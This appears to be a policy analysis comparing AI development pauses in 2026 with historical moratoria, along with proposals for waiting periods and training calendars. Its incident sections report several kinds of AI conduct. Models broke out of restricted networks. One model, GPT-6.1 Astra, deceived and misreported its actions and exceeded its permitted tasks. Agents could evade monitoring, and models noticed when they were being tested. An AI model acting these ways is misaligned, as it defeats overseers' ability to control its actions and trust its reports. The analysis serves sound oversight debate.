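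An AI pause by executive order could easily follow the same course. A president can impose a suspension in a day, but many agencies must agree on the replacement rules. Officials lose nothing by missing the deadline, while the delay hurts researchers who have no part in the drafting. But such an order could not be enforced against most frontier AI work, because its penalties are mainly lost grants. The U.S. government concedes in the policy that stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take a new law.

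### Commercial whaling, 1982 to the present

The whaling moratorium is the only one of the five that binds governments by treaty and restricts an established industry. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for its member countries. In July 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The rule required the commission to carry out a comprehensive assessment of its effects on whale stocks, and consider changing it, "by 1990 at the latest".

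The scientists did much of what the members had asked, assessing several stocks around 1990 and developing a formula for catches that a population could safely withstand. In 1993 the chair of the commission's scientific committee resigned in protest because the members would not act on the committee's advice. The commission accepted the formula in 1994 but declined to use it until members had also agreed on inspection and enforcement. Talks on inspection and enforcement broke down in the following decade, and catch limits are still zero.

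The voting rule helps explain why. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so the whaling countries needed the same large majority to lift the moratorium that its supporters had needed to impose it. In 1982 many governments supported the moratorium because they doubted that anyone could set safe limits. But by the 1990s several governments opposed commercial whaling whatever the state of the stocks, so no scientific assessment could change their votes.

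The countries that most wanted to hunt found ways around the whaling moratorium. Norway had exempted itself by objecting in time, as the treaty allows, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium, and began commercial hunting again in 2006. In 2018 the commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial catches, and Japan left the following year to hunt in its own waters. Even so, the moratorium greatly reduced the worldwide catch, and several species have recovered. People who think whales should never be hunted regard the missed review as a success.

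The 1982 whaling moratorium is the case most relevant to an international AI pause, because the participants were governments with different values and a right to leave. In both whaling and AI, some supporters of a pause want it to last until the activity is safe, and others want it to be permanent. But the whaling industry was already shrinking in 1982, and a country that gave up whaling lost little income and no military power. Some countries still left the whaling commission, and members of an AI agreement would have much stronger reasons to leave.

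### What separated the rules from the drift?

| Pause | Announced length or review date | Reviewer | Decision | Actual length | Resemblance to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No end date; meeting in early 1975 | Asilomar conference, then an NIH committee | Resume under containment rules | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the NIH guidelines | Moderate: leading researchers asked for it, but little money was at stake |
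| Bird flu, 2012 | 60 days | None named | Resume country by country | 12 months | Low: few laboratories and weak competition |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Until a new policy | Federal biosecurity board | Resume with case-by-case review | 38 months | Low: enforcement relied on grants |
| US order, 2025 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | White House science office | Ban some federal funding, review the rest | At least 15 months | Moderate: similar politics, different means of enforcement |
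| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Assessment by 1990 | International Whaling Commission | No agreement to change it | About 41 years so far | Moderate: rival governments, but a declining industry |

Five cases cannot establish causes, but they can rule out some simple explanations. Naming a reviewer and a specific product is useful but does not guarantee that a pause ends on time. The recombinant DNA committee named both and its pause stayed close to plan, while the bird flu researchers named neither and their pause lasted six times as long as planned. But the pauses under the 2025 order and the whaling commission both ran past their deadlines, even though the order named an office, a document and a date, and the commission had a scientific committee and a deadline eight years away.

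Having few participants made the biological pauses easier to start and observe. It did little to shorten the two that the US government ran, because the delay came from the officials who had to write the rules.

In the recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses, the people who had stopped wanted to start again and had a large part in deciding when, so they had a strong reason to finish the safety work. In the 2025 case, the people waiting to resume were not the ones drafting the policy, and many voters in the whaling commission did not want whaling to resume at all. An AI pause run by the companies would resemble the first two. It would be unlikely to drift, but the companies might declare the work finished too soon. A pause run by a legislature or a treaty body would be more likely to drift.

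The effect of commercial pressure is harder to judge, because none of the five pauses stopped a large and growing industry. Whaling had the most established commercial interests, and it is the only case in which participants openly left. AI companies have far more money to spend on lobbying for an end date than flu researchers had. The fact that these pauses tended to last longer than planned may therefore be a poor guide to AI, where a pause could just as well collapse early.

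The time governments needed to write rules probably carries over better to AI. NIH issued its guidelines 16 months after the agreement at Asilomar, and the US government took 19 months to turn the biosecurity board's report into a working procedure. The 2025 order's main policy took more than 14 months, even though there was already a finished policy to revise. A six-month AI pause that began without draft rules would almost certainly reach its review date before the rules were ready.

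## What have AI companies paused, and when do they review the decision?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. They could do so within hours, whereas months of drafting delayed the US government's pauses in biology. Most of the companies' pauses followed a security incident. These pauses had a condition for restarting instead of an end date, and the company itself decided when it had met the condition. However, no incident prompted Anthropic's delay of its next model, which has a review date of January 2027.

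### Pauses after incidents

After two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its researchers from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed each kind of work separately and let it resume under tighter security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI meant to release next and a hold on its largest planned run. The hold had no set end date and would last until smaller runs gave more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. Safety and alignment research lost the least time because it moved to the new, more secure systems first.

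OpenAI's new monitoring will continue after the pauses end. The company estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it had already stopped some work by then or was about to. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that, after three incidents of its own, the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their reinforcement learning. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the report. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each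 team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

Some people in the industry credited the July employee letter for these pauses. Fortune (2026) quotes a popular commentator known as Roon, who called the pauses a success for the letter but asked companies to act next time before they lose control of a model.

The next pause also followed an incident. On September 20 an OpenAI research model, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under rules OpenAI published in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes, so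 they acted too late if this alert was of that kind.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI could restart only after verifying that it had closed the gap and finishing a further round of attacks on its own defenses. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the several previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident itself.

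These conditions were better than most because they addressed the reason for the pause and engineers could tell whether they had met them. But the engineers worked for OpenAI, and the company didn't announce the restart until October 23, three weeks after it happened. A day before the announcement, two outside groups, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (a safety laboratory), had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026).

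### A model that failed its review

On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI separately shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

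The fault seems to have been tied to GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence on hard tasks, which earlier models often gave up on. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to make a model push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. OpenAI planned to look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model, but gave no date for reconsidering the release. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

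OpenAI had a finished model, a standard and a planned release date, but it did not release the model on that date. Of the decisions companies made in 2026, this one most resembles an ordinary safety review with a negative result. But the review covered release to customers, and OpenAI could continue to develop the model internally.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026. On November 30 Amodei announced that it would start in January instead, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve its security and alignment first, particularly its protection of the new model's weights. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. If Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay.

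The delay let Anthropic move more staff to security and monitoring, and those staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

The delay applies only to pretraining, so much other work continued. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It has since stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and has postponed full internal use of one model. Neither hold has a set date.

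Anthropic's six-week delay is about a fifth of the seven-month lead over China that Epoch AI estimates. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The compute overhang should be small. If installed compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, Anthropic will have about 17 percent more hardware when it starts than it would have had in November. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day because a stock index was adding the company.

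Anthropic alone will judge whether it has made enough progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public deception.

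The best outside evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In that document, dated October 26, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. The prospectus does not help anyone check the January decision, because Anthropic has not published the standard that its security and alignment must reach. It has set a review interval and named itself as the reviewer, but has not specified what evidence the review will use.

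| Company and work stopped | When it stopped | Condition for restarting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models due for release | Summer 2026 | Stronger defenses and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Summer 2026 | More evidence of alignment | Still on hold in September |
| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning | Summer 2026 | Better monitoring and containment | Mostly resumed by September 1 |
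| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its top models | September 20 | Gap closed, further attacks on its own defenses | Resumed October 1 |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | None announced | Successor released in November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November | Satisfactory security and alignment, reviewed in January | On hold |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | By November 30 | Better detection of misuse | On hold |

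### A 14-day wait for new models

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic's researchers must wait 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. They may use it immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. He wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

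Under the rule, AI can still help to build AI during the 14 days, because older versions of Claude can keep writing code. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic gives up only the extra speed that the new model would have provided, which is a small loss if that model is slightly better than the last. If the new model is a large improvement, the wait will slow Anthropic more and do more good, but 14 days may also be too short for people to understand what they have built.

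The exemption is sensible, because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults. But someone must separate safety work from capability work, and a lot of research is both. For example, if a team uses the new model to find and remove errors in training data, the next model might become more honest and also better at mathematics. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge this, but he does not assign anyone to count the days or to publish a record of which projects used the model.

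### Review intervals in company safety policies

Before 2026, the leading companies' safety policies came closer to setting a fixed schedule. They said how often the companies would test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The timing of most tests depended on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. For example, if a new algorithm gets the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles for the same amount of training compute.

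Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for a test at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six.

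How often a compute trigger applies depends on how fast a company's effective compute grows. If each year the company's largest training run uses four times as much compute and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time between tests at twelvefold yearly growth | Time trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | 2× | 3.3 months | None |
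| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 6.7 months | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 8.7 months | 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4× | 6.7 months | 6 months of accumulated improvements |

On these assumptions, the time trigger is reached first in every policy that has one. It also covers improvements that don't involve a large training run, such as giving an existing model better tools. The compute trigger covers sudden jumps, since a company that did a training run ten times as large as its last would have to test the model even if little time had passed.

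Companies have since dropped most of these numbers. In later versions of its policy, Google DeepMind promises regular testing without them. In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy replaced the fixed triggers with a public risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, what could go wrong and how its safeguards would prevent it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

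Public reports are better than private tests because outsiders can dispute them. According to the newsletter thezvi, these reports often contain embarrassing or alarming admissions, but probably no one could write a reporting requirement that is hard for companies to game. Anthropic already keeps a compliance document for the California law separate from its main policy.

### The pledge that Anthropic loosened

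Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause training whenever its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. A pause would have no fixed end date, and training would resume when the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic removed that pledge in the February 2026 version. It now promises to delay development only if it both leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. It separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic's reasoning was much the same as Rodriguez's argument against pausing alone, but it added that a company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research on the best models.

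The argument is reasonable, but a bad test result no longer leads to a pause by rule, as it did under the old policy, at least on paper. Anthropic's leaders now have to decide first whether they are ahead, which is hard to know when rivals keep their best models secret, and then whether the risk is large enough. The November delay shows that they may still choose to stop, but nobody can predict from the policy when they will.

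### What an outside review found

Anthropic's August risk report is the best example of a complete review cycle, because METR examined it afterward. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Anthropic also said it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one.

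METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. But it attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That is less reassuring for a company about to train a stronger model, which may not have the same limits.

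METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR added that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress.

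The review cycle was slow compared with the work it covered. METR's verdict came more than nine weeks after the report and about three months after the period the report described. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in between. METR had no power to delay anything, so its criticism could affect the next model only if Anthropic chose to act on it.

Evaluators who work inside a company could be faster. Anthropic has begun to host them, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. But according to thezvi, neither company has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

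### Rivals, escape clauses and antitrust law

While Anthropic was delaying its next model, its competitors were releasing theirs. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, OpenAI had been in the same position as Anthropic. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and that they did not know whether rivals applied comparable standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

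Some safety policies allow for competitive pressure. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause that would first require the company to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Both clauses are based on the assumption that one more dangerous model adds little risk once somebody has released the first. That may be true for any single company, but if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lead all the others to loosen their standards. Companies would then begin each scheduled review by checking what competitors had done since the last one.

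The obvious remedy is for companies to agree on a schedule. Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that consensus with rivals might be hard to reach. A coordinated pause might also be illegal, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to train fewer or weaker models can look like such a limit.

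On September 18, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

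Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer pauses that each company decides on alone, such as Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses. A shared calendar of review dates would be more useful, since no company would fall behind the others by following it, but it would also be much closer to the agreement that the plaintiffs describe.

### The dates in the White House accord

The government has given AI companies some shared deadlines. On September 29, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord encouraged other companies to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had done. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to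 Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The accord sets deadlines for establishing oversight but does not pause anything. The companies must hire auditors up to a month before there are common standards to audit against, and Anthropic may decide during that month whether to start pretraining. An auditor hired in December could in principle check whether Anthropic's security and alignment had improved enough, but would have only the company's own standard to apply.

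## How would waiting periods and yearly training calendars work in law?

A law could bind all AI companies in a country and spare them most of the antitrust risk of agreeing on limits among themselves. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that existing legal exemptions would protect only part of a voluntary agreement to slow down.

A waiting period would start each time a company finishes training a stronger model. A training calendar would instead give every company the same dates for starting larger runs and for submitting the results to a regulator. Both would let development continue, unlike the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed.

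### A clock for each model

Under Amodei's November 2026 proposal, a company that trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei chose this form because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips. At the other extreme, a model might one day build its successor without any human taking part or understanding the result. A waiting period separates these cases without requiring the law to list permitted tasks. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

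Suppose Congress sets the wait at 90 days and a company finishes model B on March 1, 2028. The company may use B for safety work and may sell it if it passes any release tests, but its researchers must keep using the older model A to help design model C. Like a sunset clause, the wait expires automatically on May 30 unless the agency has extended it. Once it expires, the researchers can use B to help design C.

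The wait gives people time to study a model but does not itself require anyone to do so. Amodei would also require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). METR took more than nine weeks to publish its review of Anthropic's August risk report. At that speed, a 60-day wait would end before the evaluators had finished, and a 90-day wait would leave the agency less than four weeks to act on their findings.

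Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, which thezvi supports. A state could then require a longer wait for companies that do their research there.

The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer wait. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group argues that this would delay when a model could first sabotage AI research or give its successor its own goals. The public would also probably get each new model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one, so outsiders would have time to find its faults and adapt to it.

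Both versions depend on knowing when a model is new. Companies now improve their models through frequent rounds of further training, and a company could split one large improvement into several that each look too small to count as "significantly greater". In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) define the rule in a way that would prevent this. Under a nine-month lag, researchers could use any model no more capable than those the company had trained nine months earlier, so splitting an improvement into small steps would not help. They also describe a "freeze", under which no model above a fixed capability level may do AI research, however old it is.

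### How many generations fit into a year?

Suppose a company takes *d* days to build a successor with the newest model's help and must wait *w* days before using each new model. A full cycle then lasts *d* + *w* days, so the company can build at most 365/(*d* + *w*) generations a year if each is built with its predecessor's help. The value of *d* is unknown, so the table shows three illustrative values. The middle row uses a wait of 75 days, halfway between Amodei's 60 and 90.

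| Wait before use in AI research | Generations a year if building takes 10 days | If it takes 45 days | If it takes 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 15.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 75 days | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 270 days (about nine months) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If each generation takes 45 days to build, a 75-day wait cuts the number of generations from about eight a year to three. The wait matters most if AI has made research very fast. If building takes 10 days, a 75-day wait cuts the number of generations to less than an eighth, but if it takes 200 days, the cut is only about a quarter. The AI Futures Project thinks this could win over people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, because if they are right, the rule will slow development very little.

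The formula leaves out the work that human researchers and older models keep doing during any wait, as they do under Anthropic's 14-day rule. It also counts successive generations rather than models, so a company could run several projects in parallel and finish a new model every month, as long as each project used help from models old enough to qualify. Nor does it account for the size of each step. A company allowed three generations a year has a reason to make each one a bigger jump, and critics of a pause fear large jumps most.

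Estimates of the total delay differ widely for the same reasons. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. Six 75-day waits would add 450 days. But Häggström assumes that research stops completely during each wait, which he admits is optimistic.

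Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI progress and got a much smaller number. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. They are still the better guide, because Lifland assumes that research continues during the wait. By these estimates, Amodei's proposal would give people a few extra months at a dangerous time, but not the years that Lifland thinks they need to make the risk very small.

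### One calendar for every company

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal posted on an online forum, would put all companies on one schedule. Before training a cutting-edge model, a company would file a plan with a regulator, describing how it expected the model to behave and what would make it halt the run. On January 1, the regulator would raise the maximum size of a training run, and companies with plans on file could start training up to the new limit.

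The regulator would treat all models submitted by June 30 as if they had arrived together, so a company would gain nothing by rushing to finish in February. Models submitted after that date would join a queue. From July to December, the regulator would test the models with partly secret evaluations that it kept up to date. Rival companies would get limited access to one another's models and could try to show that those models were unsafe. On December 31, the regulator would approve for sale the models that had behaved as expected and shown no sign of misalignment or deception. Safety researchers could then study the approved models for a year. The next increase in size would wait until at least one model of the new size had passed. Companies could train models two to three steps smaller without oversight.

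In a hypothetical example, the regulator sets the limit for 2028 at 10²⁷ FLOP and plans to raise it fourfold a year. Company A submits a model in March, company B on June 20 and company C in August. The regulator approves A's model on December 31 and rejects B's for deceiving the testers, while C's is still in the queue. On January 1, 2029, the limit rises to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for all three. Anyone may now train models of up to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two fourfold steps below the limit, without asking for permission.

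The example shows two weaknesses in the plan. A single approval raises the limit for everyone, so B may train a larger model even though its last one failed. And by 2030, once the limit has risen again, B's rejected model will be small enough to need no approval. This is meant to protect companies, since an unfair regulator could delay a model but not ban it forever. That is reasonable if the regulator made a mistake, but B's model really was deceptive. A better rule would bar the release of a failed model, whatever its size, until its developer fixed the fault.

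The calendar also gives researchers little time. One aim of the plan is to let them study models of one size before companies train the next. But if the limit rises every January 1, companies can begin larger runs the day after the regulator approves the previous ones. Researchers would then have about six months, until the end of June, to turn what they learned into tests for the next models. The plan does not specify the length of the cycle, and extending it to 18 months or two years would solve this problem but would slow progress.

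The plan relies mainly on access to the US market for enforcement. A large training run is so expensive that few companies would start one if they could not sell the result in the United States, just as drug companies rarely pursue a medicine that the Food and Drug Administration would reject. This would not deter a foreign government that wants a model for its own use.

### When small models are the strong ones

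A calendar based on training compute works only if the most capable models also take the most compute to train, which is no longer reliably true. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report from IT之家. None of those models would have needed approval in the example above, although they were among the best in the world.

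The Rolling Thresholds plan acknowledges that it does not regulate better algorithms. The discussion below it defends this choice on the grounds that a regulator can count compute and run tests prepared in advance, but probably cannot recognize an important new algorithm. One reader replied that a company stuck at the limit might find a way to do existing tasks with 10 to 100 times fewer resources, and would then have a strong incentive to use the method itself and never submit the model. Lowering the limit each year would help only if the regulator could estimate how fast algorithms were improving.

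Another solution is to limit what models can do, regardless of how much compute they used. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit. OpenAI wants the test for the first limit to be monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing and why. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable.

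The suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how uncertain they are. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from lowering perplexity, and that the measure stays useful when ordinary benchmarks become too easy.

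Kaplan replied on December 4 that pretraining loss misses too much. Companies use it to measure the model before reinforcement learning, which can make the model far more capable without changing the loss. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
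|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3, which is a serious problem for a legal limit. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far better.

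Kaplan also expects companies to game the number and to respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning. If the tasks in that training have flaws, a model can learn to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining have tended to score lower on misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on pretraining might therefore push companies toward worse-behaved models. Kaplan concedes that the comparison is weak evidence, because newer models are better at noticing when someone is testing them.

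Pachocki anticipated some of this, and Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses he named, including that companies test on different data and that perplexity does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and a small improvement near that minimum could mean a large gain in ability. A regulator that lowered the permitted loss in equal steps might therefore allow larger and larger gains.

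OpenAI's proposal also sets no schedule. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that Pachocki also did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Anthropic's Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. Kaplan's response to OpenAI also includes a waiting period, in which companies would delay using new models to develop their successors.

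### Use inside the company

Under the Rolling Thresholds calendar, companies need approval to sell a model but not to use it themselves. A company that finished a model on March 1 could use it for AI research for ten months before the regulator's decision. If each generation took 45 days to build, the company could build six more in that time, as long as each stayed within the size limit. It would then submit whichever model it preferred.

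Much of the danger now lies in developers' internal use of their models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had not sped up much. The acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included.

A waiting period would restrict research but not sales, so it would cover a company's internal use of its models. The two designs therefore fit together well, because the calendar would control which models reach the public and the waiting period would control how soon a company could use its own models to build others. But the law would have to start the waiting period when training ends rather than when the company submits the model. Inspectors would also need access to the company's systems, because outsiders can't see when training ends.

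### What counts as AI research?

To enforce a waiting period, someone has to check whether a new model is helping with AI research. The AI Futures Project believes auditors with employee-level access could learn to do this. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, face the same overlap between safety and capability work that complicates Anthropic's 14-day rule. They count any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer, and admit that they cannot define it crisply. A waiting period that used their definition would bar a company from using its newest model for a lot of useful safety research, while a looser definition would let the company describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

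The AI Futures Project's compute-share option partly avoids this problem, because companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the compute reserved for safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The group would start the minimum share at 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies cheated, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the rules worked. But companies would keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the research less relevant to their real models.

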